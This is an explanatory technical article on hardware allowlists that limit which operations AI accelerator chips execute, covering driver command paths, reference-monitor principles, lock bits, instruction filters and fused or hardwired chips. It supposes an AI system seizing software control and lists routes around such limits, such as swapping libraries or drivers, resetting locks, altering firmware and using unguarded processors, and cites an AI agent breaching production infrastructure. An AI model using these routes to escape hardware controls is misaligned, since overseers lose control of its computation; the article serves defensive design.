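# Hardware limits on which operations an AI system's chips will execute

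## How a chip is told what to do, and where a filter can stand

A hardware permission list (also called a whitelist or allowlist) specifies which operations a computer chip may perform. The chip's own circuits enforce the list by blocking every other operation, whatever the software instructs. Computers in the 1970s already had circuits that kept each program inside its own part of memory, and a phone that installs only approved applications works in a similar way. The newer proposal is to put such lists on the chips that run artificial intelligence. An AI system can only do what its chips compute, so a limit in the chip might hold even if the surrounding software fails or the AI system takes control of that software.

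The chips discussed here are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. An operation here means anything a chip can do on command, from a single addition to a whole matrix multiplication. An instruction is the coded command for one operation. How much a permission list can achieve depends heavily on where it sits between the model's code and the circuits.

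### From a line of code to the start command

When a language model written with PyTorch, a widely used software framework, multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the model's code calls a function named torch.matmul. PyTorch checks the matrices' sizes and number format and, as *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes, passes 16-bit work to cuBLAS, a library from the chipmaker NVIDIA. cuBLAS chooses a kernel, a small program that runs on the accelerator, and calls NVIDIA's CUDA software to launch it.

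All of this happens in ordinary software on the host computer's main processor. Either the framework or the library could block the multiplication, but anyone able to replace the library could remove the block. Replacing libraries is normal practice. *CUDA-L2*, for example, presents kernels produced through reinforcement learning that outperform cuBLAS at matrix multiplication.

Software called the driver then turns the launch request into commands for the hardware. Much of NVIDIA's driver is closed-source, but Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, reconstructed the commands it sends. The half of the driver that runs with an ordinary program's privileges writes the commands into a buffer in memory, then adds an eight-byte entry to a queue, giving the buffer's address and length. It then writes to a "doorbell"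 register on the GPU to signal that there is new work. A fetch unit on the GPU reads the queue entry, uses it to find the commands, and passes the work to the engines that compute or copy data.

The other half of the driver runs in the privileged core of the operating system. A filter there would normally miss the jobs, because the unprivileged half writes to the doorbell directly for speed, and the operating system only sets up the memory mapping beforehand. Yan and colleagues modified the privileged half, which is open source, so that each doorbell write paused the program while they read the commands. A filter could presumably block jobs the same way, but only until somebody loaded the unmodified driver.

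A filter could also be placed in firmware, the low-level code on the GPU's own control processors. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes a control processor that takes over initialization and management tasks from the driver. But in the path that Yan and colleagues traced, the fetch unit collects each job from the queue without going through the firmware. On GPUs of this design, firmware therefore looks better suited to loading a permission list at start-up than to checking every job against it.

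The path ends at the accelerator's registers, small hardware stores that hold its settings. On the simple accelerator in *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), one job, a matrix multiplication, takes exactly 12 register writes. Six give the addresses of the inputs, the weights and the output, three give the matrix sizes, two hold control settings, and the last sets the start bit. The accelerator runs whatever its registers contain when the start bit arrives, so a single altered output address sends the result to the wrong place. El-Hadedy puts a gate circuit on the only route to the registers.

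A GPU has one more level, because the kernel is itself a sequence of instructions. A GPU consists of many independent processors, each containing tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying small matrices, as *Optimal Software Pipelining and Warp Specialization for Tensor Core GPUs* (2025) explains. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, one tensor-core instruction handles a tile of up to 256 × 256 × 16, according to *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025). The example multiplication therefore takes 16 × 16 × 256 = 65,536 such instructions. Switching to another library does not avoid a filter at this level if the work still needs the tensor cores. But the filter receives 65,536 nearly identical fragments, with no information about the matrix they belong to.

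A filter at any of these places must be fast, which limits what it can do. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) reports how many kernel launches small language models needed to generate text on NVIDIA's H100. Llama-3.2-1B needed about 850 for each output token (a word or piece of a word). OLMoE-1B/7B, which routes each token through a few of many sub-networks, needed about 9,300. Each launch takes at least 4.7 microseconds. If launches had to wait in line for a one-microsecond check, the check would add about nine milliseconds per token to the 44 that launching already takes for OLMoE.

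A list of approved programs for one model could be short, although the chip would have to check it constantly. In the same measurements, OLMoE's 93,053 launches over ten tokens involved only 222 distinct kernel names, and Llama's 8,475 involved 77.

### What independence from software requires

The case against relying on software filters is more than fifty years old. A panel working for the US Air Force asked how one computer could serve users with different security clearances when some of those users might write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of authorized references. The monitor has to meet three conditions.

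- It must always be invoked. If the check lapses for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two conditions themselves. On an accelerator the same would go for any driver or debugging port that reaches the registers by another route.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is no check.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that the first condition holds.

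Anderson applied these to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a register that confined each program to its own memory. But to read or write a file, a program called the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

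Today's AI software stacks have a similar problem. They are large and partly closed to outside inspection, and the software that would refuse operations runs alongside the software that needs restraining. El-Hadedy points to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where an AI agent gained access to production machine-learning infrastructure. El-Hadedy concludes that valid credentials do not guarantee intended behaviour.

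Circuits can be far smaller. The hardware off-switch in Petrie (2025), *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, consists of many copies of a checking circuit with about 40,000 transistors, on a chip with 80 billion. But a smaller circuit does not help meet the first condition. One attack Petrie lists is to rewrite a workload so that it uses only parts of the chip that no checking circuit guards, and the remedy is to audit the whole layout.

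A check built into hardware can still depend on software. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described the memory guard of their time as a register holding two numbers, the lowest address a program could use and the length of the range above it. Circuits compared every memory reference with those numbers. Letting every program change the register would have defeated the protection, so the processor allowed changes only while an extra bit was on. The operating system, a large program, ran with that bit on and set the limits that the hardware enforced.

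The same question applies to an operation register, the equivalent store for a list of permitted operations. Full independence means that the restricted software cannot reach the accelerator by another route, change the list, or restart the chip into a state from before the list was there. Resetting El-Hadedy's gate clears its secret key and its memory of past jobs, so the design depends on preventing untrusted software from triggering a reset.

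Some code must load the list, and that code must itself be verified. Chipmakers start this chain of verification with code in read-only memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, the first code on an NVIDIA control processor has to be immutable and hardwired. That code verifies the signature on the most privileged firmware, which then verifies the less privileged kinds. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, from the same documentation, describes a dedicated security processor on the more recent Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. It starts from read-only memory at power-on and runs independently of the host's main processor. No other firmware runs until the security processor has finished its checks.

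Current GPUs already contain part of what a permission list needs, a component that starts before the host's software and that the host cannot rewrite. This component controls which firmware runs but does not check the multiplications that follow.

### Lists of what is permitted and lists of what is forbidden

A filter could instead block a list of forbidden operations and allow the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder advise against this. Their principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to refuse access unless it is permitted. They argue that omissions from a permission list are easier to detect, because a legitimate user who is wrongly refused will complain, while an operation missing from a forbidden list goes through and nobody notices in normal use.

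Blackwell introduced a tensor-core instruction, tcgen05.mma, that earlier chips lacked. A list of forbidden instructions carried over from an earlier chip would let it through, whereas a list of permitted instructions would block it until someone approved it.

A permission list blocks any instruction its author didn't think to list, but it doesn't help when a listed instruction permits more than the author knew. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, can multiply numbers in a four-bit format. NVIDIA's documentation assigns this work to a machine instruction called OMMA and eight-bit work to another, QMMA, but *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports a test in which the four-bit multiplication used QMMA instead. If a regulator had relied on the documentation to block four-bit arithmetic on that chip, a forbidden list naming OMMA would have failed without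 warning. A permission list that included QMMA for eight-bit work would also have let the four-bit work through.

Permission lists are also harder to run. Saltzer and Schroeder call a refusal safe, but for a company serving a model to customers it means an outage. New kernels appear all the time, and if the list names approved programs, each new kernel needs approval before anyone can use it.

Their principle of complete mediation, that every access to every object must be checked, is close to Anderson's first condition but goes further in two ways. It covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are most tempted to allow unchecked access. It also calls for suspicion of any scheme that saves time by storing the result of an earlier check. With 222 kernel names and 93,053 launches, designers would be strongly tempted to store results, which is probably reasonable if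 withdrawing a permission also erases the stored result.

### Whom the filter is meant to restrain

Proposals for hardware limits have different adversaries in mind, and a design that holds against one may be useless against another.

One candidate is the AI system running on the chip. Its weights are numbers that the accelerator multiplies, and they cannot submit commands themselves. The system can reach the chip's controls only through software, using code it writes or accounts it holds or takes over. It therefore resembles the user who worried Anderson's panel, someone with legitimate access who can also program. El-Hadedy's gate is designed for software in this position, whether faulty or hostile, and is not specific to AI. The software it guards against is "the accelerator's own operator and not an intruder", and physical attacks are out of scope.

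Most proposals for governing AI chips aim to constrain the owner, or whoever holds the chip after a theft or an illegal resale. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie proposes signed licences that expire, so that a chip would run only for owners with regulatory approval. The design is meant to withstand a clandestine billion-dollar project and, more ambitiously, a state with the chips in its laboratories. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists power-seeking AI agents among the dangers, but the attackers it wants the hardware to withstand are well-resourced organizations, up to states. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are also designed to resist people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes them as a second processor that monitors everything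 going into and out of the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which is useful only against people who could physically attack the hardware.

Commercial hardware security is usually designed to stop outsiders who break in over a network or secretly install altered firmware on a machine. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the iPhone's block on unauthorized applications as an everyday example. It also warns that such commercial mechanisms are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

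Two simpler mechanisms restrict more than one party. A register that software cannot change after start-up restricts all software, whether an engineer, an intruder or an AI system wrote it, but probably not a person who can open the machine. A chip also cannot execute an operation that its designers left out, no matter who requests it.

The choice of adversary also changes what counts as success. Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so a few unlocked chips would be tolerable. If the adversary is an AI system that needs only one unguarded accelerator, even one unlocked chip would be a failure. An owner who wants to restrain an AI system can decide what goes on the list, but someone else must decide if the owner is the one being restrained.

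## Registers that permit or refuse single instructions

Every processor refuses some instructions. When a program contains a bit pattern that matches none of the chip's instructions, the processor raises a fault. It abandons the instruction, saves its place in the program and jumps to a routine in the operating system. An operation register makes the processor also refuse instructions that it could otherwise execute. The designs described here come from ordinary processors, where the aim is usually to stop one part of a program from switching off the protection around another part. Only some of their methods would carry over to accelerators.

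### A chip with 16 operations

A small hypothetical chip has 16-bit instructions. The first four bits give the operation number, from 0 to 15, and the other twelve specify the registers that hold the result and the inputs. Operation 3 is ADD and operation 5 is MUL, which multiplies two numbers. Operation 13 is MATMUL, which multiplies two small matrices. Operation 14 is SETLIST, which writes a new value into the operation register.

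The operation register has 16 bits, one per operation, numbered from the right starting at 0. A 1 permits the operation and a 0 refuses it. If the owner wants to permit everything except MATMUL and SETLIST, bits 13 and 14 must be 0, and the register holds 1001 1111 1111 1111.

Suppose the next instruction is 0011 0001 0010 0100.

1. **Decode.** The decoder splits off the first four bits, 0011, which is the number 3. The instruction is an ADD that takes its inputs from registers 2 and 4 and puts the result in register 1.
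2. **Look up.** The number 3 selects bit 3 of the operation register, which is 1.
3. **Execute or fault.** The chip carries out the addition and writes the result.

If the instruction is 1101 0001 0010 0100 instead, the decoder extracts the number 13, and bit 13 is 0. The chip holds back the signals that would start the matrix circuit and write the result, and it raises a fault. The lookup needs only a 16-way selector made of a few dozen logic gates. It can run while the decoder identifies which registers to read, so it should add almost no delay.

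After the fault, the operating system's fault routine can either end the program or compute the matrix product with the permitted MUL and ADD instructions and then resume the program. Operating systems have long used such substitution to run floating-point programs on chips without floating-point circuits. The hardware therefore guarantees only that the matrix circuit stays idle.

The 0 in bit 14 blocks SETLIST, the only instruction that can write to the operation register. No program on the chip can now change the list, unless a debugging port or some other route also gives access to the register. A reset would still clear the register.

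### Who can still write to a "read-only" register

Chip manuals use "read-only" in several senses. RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, identifies control registers by 12-bit addresses, and two bits of each address show whether software may write through it. Trying to write through a read-only address raises a fault. But the counter of elapsed clock cycles has both a read-only address for ordinary programs and a writable one for the most privileged software.

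An operation register could be read-only in three ways.

| Kind | Who can still change it | What a reset does |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired: each bit has a permanent connection to 0 or 1 | No software; only the manufacturer, in a new version of the chip | Nothing |
| Writable only from a more privileged mode | Any code running in that mode, at any time | Restores the designers' starting value, which may permit everything |
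| Writable until a lock bit is set | Nobody until the next reset, then whatever code runs first | Clears the lock and usually the list as well |

A hard-wired list is the strongest kind, but nobody can correct a mistake in it. It suits an operation that should never run on any copy of the chip. The designers could also leave out the circuit for such an operation, or the manufacturer could disable it with a fuse.

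Most existing switches for groups of instructions can be changed only by privileged software. RISC-V has a user mode for programs, a supervisor mode for the operating system and a machine mode for firmware. A register named misa has one bit for each extension of the basic instruction set, such as M for integer multiplication and V for operations on whole vectors of numbers. A chip may let machine-mode software clear one of these bits, and the extension's instructions then behave as though the chip lacked them. A reset restores the full set of extensions that the chip supports, so they are all available until firmware disables some of them. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

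Recent Intel x86 server chips disable their matrix instructions, an extension named AMX, by default, which is the safer choice. The instructions raise a fault until the operating system sets two bits in a control register, XCR0, and both bits are 0 after a reset. A hypervisor, the software that runs several operating systems on one machine, can also intervene, because any attempt by a guest operating system to write XCR0 transfers control to the hypervisor.

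The register is only as trustworthy as the software that can write to it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *GENESIS*, note that the core of a typical operating system runs all its parts at the same, highest level of privilege, so one vulnerability in it can compromise the whole system. They describe a bit in the x86 register CR0 that makes the core respect read-only markings on memory. An attacker who controls the core can switch that bit off, which lets the core write to all memory, including pages marked read-only.

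They address this by splitting the core in two, without adding hardware. A small inner part has exclusive control over the memory-protection registers, and the large outer part must send it a request for each change. The inner part checks the request and makes the change itself. Far less code can then write to the registers, although Lee and colleagues assume that the inner part has no exploitable bugs and that the machine started securely.

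A lock bit can stop even the operating system from changing an instruction's permission. For example, the x86 instruction VMXON, which switches on hardware support for hypervisors, has a permission bit in a feature-control register that also holds a lock bit. Firmware normally sets both bits while the machine starts, and any later attempt to write to the register raises a fault until the next reset. VMXON also faults if the register is unlocked, so firmware cannot permit the instruction without also locking the permission.

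RISC-V's memory protection has a lock of this kind. Each entry in a list of memory regions has a lock bit. Once that bit is set, the entry ignores writes until a reset and applies even to machine mode, the processor's most privileged mode. The entries control access to memory rather than which instructions run, but they show that a standard processor can have a rule that its most privileged software cannot lift.

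A lock is weakest between a reset and the moment when firmware sets the lock. An AI system that restarts the machine gets the same list back if the firmware is intact, but if it can also alter the firmware, it can write its own list and lock that instead. Waking from a deep sleep can also clear these registers, and the firmware then has to set them again.

An owner who wants to limit an AI system would probably choose the lock, because it holds until the next restart, when the owner can change the list. The lock alone does very little to restrain the owner, who decides when the machine restarts and may be able to choose the firmware. Restraining the owner would also require firmware that only an outside party can sign.

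### When the check happens

The 16-operation chip checks each instruction before executing it. Designs for real processors check at different points, and the timing determines whether the hardware can prevent an operation or only report it.

*Aberdeen Architecture* (Jungwirth, 2021), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation to each instruction. Jungwirth observes that current processors execute instructions without any verification and do not distinguish safe instructions from coding errors or malicious instructions. The proposed processor surrounds the circuits that execute instructions with monitors. Each monitor is a state machine, a circuit that moves between a fixed set of states according to fixed rules. The monitors are the most trusted level of the design, followed by the execution circuits, the operating system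 and then applications. The execution circuits cannot change the monitors.

The monitors enforce more than a list of permitted operations. One handles the execution of instructions and another the use of memory pages. A third checks that the program follows a permitted path from one instruction to the next, and a fourth applies similar rules to the movement of data. Labels attached to the program set outer bounds for the whole program and stricter ones for individual instructions. The monitors could refuse an ADD that a simple list would always permit if the program reached it from the wrong place. Jungwirth presents the design as a concept, with a simulation of two state machines and a prototype still in progress, so its overhead on a real chip is still unknown.

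In *FlexFilt* (2021), Delshadtehrani, Canakci and colleagues built a narrower filter that works. They started from a problem with an Intel feature that lets a program divide its memory into regions and switch access to each region on or off. Any part of the program can execute the instruction that switches access, WRPKRU, so malicious code inside the program can give itself access to every region unless something confines WRPKRU to a few trusted functions.

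Earlier systems tried to do this in software, by scanning programs for the forbidden instruction. This is difficult on x86 because instructions vary in length and can start at any byte. The bytes of WRPKRU can appear by accident inside a longer instruction or across the boundary between two, and an attacker who can redirect the program can jump to those bytes and execute them. Programs also generate new code while they run. When Delshadtehrani and colleagues loaded the front page of the shopping site Tmall, the browser generated 366,003 bytes of executable code, about 90 memory pages. Scanning a page takes only a few microseconds, but replacing what the scan finds can slow programs substantially. They cite rewriting tools that slowed standard benchmarks by 34% on one processor and 60% on another.

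*Making 'syscall' a Privilege not a Right* (Yang, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2024) describes another software approach, which illustrates how much work it takes to reserve a single instruction without new hardware. Programs use that instruction, syscall, to request services from the operating system. One version of the system writes a syscall instruction at a random address just before each use and erases it afterwards. Untrusted code cannot read the surrounding memory, and a wrong guess at the address triggers a trap. The method runs faster than the standard Linux tool for intercepting such requests, but it relies on a trustworthy operating system.

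FlexFilt avoids the scanning by checking each instruction as it executes, regardless of how the bytes got there. Each of its four filters holds a 32-bit pattern and a 32-bit mask that marks which bits to ignore. A filter can match a single instruction or a family of them. For example, four RISC-V branch instructions share the same seven-bit operation code and one other bit, so a filter that compares only those eight bits matches all four.

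FlexFilt can block different instructions in different parts of a program. It assigns every page of code to one of 16 domains, and a 64-bit register holds four bits for each domain, one per filter. When an instruction reaches the execution stage, the hardware finds the domain of its page, reads the four bits and compares the instruction with all four filters at once. If a filter matches and its bit for that domain is on, the processor raises an illegal-instruction fault. This allows a program to restrict the WRPKRU instruction to trusted functions.

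FlexFilt works as a blocklist, because it lets through any instruction that matches no filter. Reversing the logic would make it an allowlist, but its four patterns are too few to cover every instruction a normal program needs.

To prevent changes, a program can use one filter to refuse the instructions that configure FlexFilt, and the hardware can seal that filter. The 16-operation chip with SETLIST switched off works the same way. Four separate filters apply to the operating system's kernel. Only machine-mode software can configure these, and it does so before Linux starts. In one test, Delshadtehrani and colleagues permitted certain instructions in a single function of the Linux kernel, and the hardware refused them everywhere else in the kernel. In another, they exploited a memory bug to inject a forbidden instruction into an untrusted function, and the hardware refused it too.

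The measured overhead is low. Across 18 standard benchmark programs, the average slowdown was below 0.1%, nearly all of it from saving and restoring the filters' settings whenever the operating system switched between programs. Delshadtehrani and colleagues put the extra circuit area at about 1%, which appears to be a share of the whole test chip. Their counts work out to 1.7% more logic cells and 3.3% more one-bit storage cells than in the original processor. They ran the tests on a reprogrammable chip, using a simple processor that starts one instruction at a time and runs at 25 megahertz. The tests don't show whether the method would keep up on a processor more than a hundred times faster.

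*FireGuard* (Jiang, Ainsworth and Jones, 2025) adds instruction analysis to a fast processor. The test processor completes up to four instructions per cycle at a modelled 3.2 gigahertz, or up to 12.8 billion a second, and executes them out of order to save time. The researchers found bottlenecks at every stage of adding the analysis, from collecting the data to distributing it. They addressed these with four small lookup tables working in parallel, one for each instruction that can finish in a cycle. Ten bits of the instruction select one of 1,024 entries, and the entry determines whether to pass the instruction on for analysis and which data to send with it. Small auxiliary processors then analyse what they receive.

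The slowdown depends almost entirely on the analysis. With four auxiliary processors, a check that functions return to the place that called them slowed programs by 2.1%. A search for memory errors slowed them by 39% with four auxiliary processors and 6% with twelve. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the additions would take less than 1% of the silicon in chips such as Apple's M1 Pro. A permission list needs the lookup but none of the analysis, so its slowdown should be near the low end.

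FireGuard examines instructions after they have finished. It can report a forbidden operation so that software can stop the program, but the operation has already run. Jiang and colleagues chose this point because an out-of-order processor puts its results back into program order only at the end. A permission list could be checked earlier. Out-of-order processors already detect invalid instructions in the decoder, mark them, and raise the fault when those instructions' turn comes in program order. The decoder could mark a refused instruction the same way, so that it never reaches the circuit that would execute it.

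### Instructions that a list fails to separate

The ten bits that FireGuard uses are enough to sort instructions into groups for analysis but too few for a precise permission list. In RISC-V, the instructions for adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers have the same ten bits and differ only in another part of the instruction. A permission table based on those ten bits would have to permit or refuse all three together. FlexFilt compares all 32 bits and can distinguish the three.

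Delshadtehrani and colleagues acknowledge that FlexFilt can check every bit of an instruction but cannot refuse one because of the values in the registers or memory it uses. They consider extending the filters to cover those values, which would widen each filter from 32 bits to 288 and move the check to the last stage of execution. Yang and colleagues describe a similar gap in a filter that Linux applies to system calls. It can read the values in the registers but not the memory they point to, so it can refuse all requests to open files but cannot refuse only requests for a particular file name.

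Whoever writes the list also has to find every instruction with the same effect as the one being blocked. Intel processors have a protection that stops the operating system's core from accidentally touching a program's memory, and an instruction named stac lifts it temporarily. Lee and colleagues note that two older instructions, popf and iret, can change the same setting, so blocking only stac does not secure the protection. The switch that turns the protection on is one bit of a control register, CR4, which also holds switches for other features, so permission to write to CR4 covers all of them.

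ISA-Grid, a design presented in 2023 at the computer-architecture conference ISCA, addresses this last problem. It divides software, including the operating system's core, into domains with separate permissions for instructions and control registers. A permission can cover single bits of a register, so one part of the core could be allowed to change only one switch in CR4. The designers built ISA-Grid into a RISC-V processor on a reprogrammable chip and into a simulated x86 processor, and measured a slowdown of less than 1% on real applications.

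Finer permissions require longer lists, which people may not be able to compile reliably by hand. *Automatic ISA analysis for Secure Context Switching* (2025) addresses the similar task of working out which registers to clear when a processor switches between software that should not share secrets. Developers often overlook some of these registers, and the manuals they would have to consult are hundreds or thousands of pages long. The paper proposes computing the list from a machine-readable description of the instruction set, written in the Sail language, that specifies what each instruction changes. The same approach could presumably find every instruction that alters a given protection, but it requires a complete description, which a chipmaker may not have published.

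### From processors to accelerators

None of these designs would restrain a GPU if they were built into the host computer's main processor. The host starts a GPU job with a doorbell write, which is an ordinary store instruction, the same kind it uses to save a number in memory. The GPU kernel's instructions pass through the host as data. A list on the host could block the host's own matrix instructions, such as AMX, in case software moved its work there, but it could not identify the GPU's instructions.

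The operation register would have to be in the accelerator. The 16-operation chip's method fits a GPU quite well, because each of the GPU's many processors fetches and decodes its own instructions. NVIDIA's GPUs could treat a refused instruction as they already treat an illegal one, which stops the kernel with an error and forces the program that launched it to restart before it can use the GPU again. The kernel may already have written part of its output when it stops.

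Checking each instruction would slow an AI chip less than an ordinary processor. One lookup in FlexFilt often covers a single addition, while a full-sized tensor-core instruction on Blackwell performs about a million multiplications, so even a slow check would add little to the total time.

Copying the register is harder. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 processors, and each would need its own copy of the list or a protected connection to a shared one. The copies would all have to be in place before the first kernel started and survive a reset of only part of the chip. If even one processor's list were left open, a program could run the forbidden instructions there, though more slowly. Petrie's analysis of off-switches describes a similar weakness in unguarded parts of the chip.

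The gap around operands is also wider on an accelerator, because more of what an instruction does is specified outside it. Blackwell's main tensor-core instruction takes some of its settings, including the tile size and the exact number formats, from a descriptor that the program places in a register beforehand. A filter that reads only the instruction could refuse a whole family of tensor-core arithmetic, but to refuse one format within that family, it would also have to read the descriptor. Delshadtehrani and colleagues left that extension for future work. The overhead might be more acceptable here because it would be spread over a million multiplications.

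Simpler accelerators have no stream of instructions to filter. On El-Hadedy's accelerator, jobs differ only in the values written to the registers. A permission bit for each operation would be of little use there, and a check has to consider the job as a whole.

Domains like FlexFilt's could make instruction filtering on GPUs more selective. Pages of code that belong to approved kernels could be allowed to run tensor-core instructions, and all other pages could be limited to ordinary arithmetic. In FlexFilt the operating system marks the pages, and on current GPUs the host's driver sets up the memory. Software that controlled the driver could therefore mark its own kernel as approved, unless the GPU's own signed firmware did the marking instead.

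An outside party could not write the list of instructions to permit or refuse on its own. NVIDIA publishes the names of its GPUs' machine instructions but not how their bits are laid out, and the instructions change from one generation to the next. NVIDIA would have to supply the list or the means to check it.

The simplest useful register setting would refuse every tensor-core instruction. On an H100, this would leave a peak of about 67 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, compared with roughly 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores. The chip could still multiply the same matrices with permitted instructions, at perhaps a fifteenth of the speed.

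## Operations left out of the chip or disabled after manufacture

An operation register blocks the use of circuits that are present and working. A manufacturer can set a stricter limit by making the chip unable to perform the operation at all. It can leave the circuit out of the design, disconnect it with a fuse before sale, or disable it later with an update. Chipmakers have done all three for ordinary commercial and technical reasons, and the results show how well such limits hold.

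### Missing, fused and disabled circuits

Leaving a circuit out requires no secret key or trusted firmware, and an inspector could in principle confirm the omission from the chip's layout. As with a hard-wired permission list, nobody can correct a mistake in chips already sold.

Leaving an operation out of a chip may remove only the fastest way to get a result, just as blocking the H100's tensor-core instructions would. NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 1660, a graphics card from 2019, has no tensor cores, but it can run small language models using its ordinary arithmetic circuits.

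A fuse is a tiny link that the manufacturer can permanently alter with a pulse of current, usually while testing the finished chip. The chip reads its fuses each time it starts and keeps the corresponding circuits off. Fuses let a company sell one design as several products. The full H100 design has 144 processors, but NVIDIA sells its fastest version with 132 of them working, so chips with a few defective processors are still usable. A regulator could likewise ask for a restricted version of an existing chip without waiting for a new design. The disabled circuit is still in the silicon, though, so the limit depends on how hard it is to bypass the connection between the fuse and the circuit.

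Microcode is firmware inside a processor that translates complicated instructions into simpler internal steps. A new version can change what an instruction does, or make it fail. Updating microcode is the only one of the three methods that routinely reaches chips already in use, but it is the weakest. Intel's processors accept only microcode that Intel has signed, but they lose the update when the power goes off, so the machine's firmware or operating system has to load it again at each start. An owner who never installs the update keeps the old behaviour.

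### Two features that Intel withdrew

Intel's transactional memory, TSX, lets a program make a group of memory changes as a single unit. If another part of the program interferes, the processor discards the whole group, and the program falls back on a slower method. Intel found a flaw in how TSX ordered memory operations. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel Disables TSX for More CPUs via Microcode Updates*, the company seems to have known about the flaw by June 2018 and released a first fix that October. On 8 June 2021 it released microcode that turned TSX off by default.

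Intel lists several chip families from its sixth to ninth generations as affected, and a second update that year added more, including some tenth-generation chips. After the update, the instruction that starts a transaction still runs, but the transaction always aborts. Programs written for TSX already needed a fallback, so they keep working without TSX. By default, the processor still reports that it supports TSX, but a new status bit indicates to updated software that every transaction will fail.

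The update could therefore slow programs down but not make their results incorrect. Intel warned only that some programs "might experience a change in performance". Slashdot's *Intel To Disable TSX By Default On More CPUs With New Microcode* (2021) quotes a report, based on Intel's earlier figures, that TSX had made certain programs about 40% faster and some database tests four to five times faster. Such programs could slow down the most, while those that never used TSX were unaffected. The change was also reversible. Red Hat's *Intel June 2021 Microcode Update* notes that the forced abort can be turned off for software development.

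The other feature, AVX-512, is a set of instructions that operate on 512 bits of data at once. Intel had promoted it heavily but decided not to support it on its Alder Lake desktop and laptop processors, which combine large cores with small cores that cannot execute it. In November 2021, Cutress and Frumusanu reported in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* that the AVX-512 circuits were still in the silicon and that Intel had said it would fuse them off.

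Intel's *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?* acknowledges that some early Alder Lake desktop chips shipped without the fuse setting that disables AVX-512. On these chips, some motherboards' firmware let owners turn the instructions back on. *Intel Starts Fusing Off AVX-512 In Alder Lake Silicon* (Killian, March 2022) reported that Intel had begun using fuses to prevent this. The change applied to new production, so owners of the early chips could still get around the restriction.

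AVX-512 instructions matter for AI work on ordinary processors. AleksandarK reports in *AVX-512 Doubles Intel 5th Gen "Emerald Rapids" Xeon Processor Performance* that enabling them on a 64-core Intel server chip doubled average throughput across a range of programs and sped up some AI tasks more than tenfold. Because these results come from a different chip, they don't measure what Alder Lake's owners lost.

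In the AVX-512 case, Intel was able to blow the fuses and said that it would, but the mismatch between its statement and its chips became public only because reviewers tested them. A regulator, or anyone else relying on a fused limit, would therefore need to test samples from each production batch.

### Chips that can run only one model

A programmable chip can usually work around a missing circuit, so the way to rule out an operation completely is to make the chip non-programmable. An AI model consists of a fixed sequence of calculations and a large set of weights learned in training. A GPU loads the weights from memory like any other data, so it can run any model that fits. A hardwired chip has the weights built into its circuits, so it cannot load different ones.

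*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a chip could run GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights, with the weights existing only as the routes of the chip's wires. Each weight has four bits, so it can take only 16 values. Suppose an artificial neuron has inputs 2, 1 and 4 and weights 3, 5 and 3. An ordinary chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get 6 + 5 + 12 = 23. The hardwired neuron has a separate region for each possible weight. Wires carry the inputs 2 and 4 to the region for weight 3, and the input 1 to the region for weight 5. The chip adds the inputs within each region before multiplying, so it computes 3 × (2 + 4) + 5 × 1 = 23. A real neuron in this design has 2,880 inputs but needs only 16 multiplications.

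This arrangement also reduces manufacturing costs. A chip is printed layer by layer through photomasks, which work like stencils. Building the weights directly into the transistors would have required more than 200 different sets of masks, costing about $6 billion. Liu and colleagues put the weights in a few upper layers of wiring, so the 16 chips in their system share 60 of 70 mask layers. They estimate $184 million for the first system and $44.3 million for each later change of weights. A model with a trillion weights would cost about $462 million.

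Liu and colleagues have laid out and simulated the design but not manufactured it. They calculate a speed of 249,960 tokens a second in total across up to 216 texts at once. Their claim that this is 5,555 times the speed of an H100 deserves little weight, because it assumes that the H100 produces only 45 tokens a second, and an H100 serving many users at once is far faster.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes a similar approach for small models and compares it to the game cartridges of the 1980s and 1990s. It estimates that if a manufacturer made 10,000 of each, a chip for a model with 1.1 billion weights would cost $52, and a package of eight chiplets for a model with 7 billion would cost $165. The chips do not fetch, decode or execute instructions, so there are none for an attacker to replace or for a filter to check. The paper also estimates that extracting the weights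 from a chip would cost an attacker 25 times as much as copying them from software.

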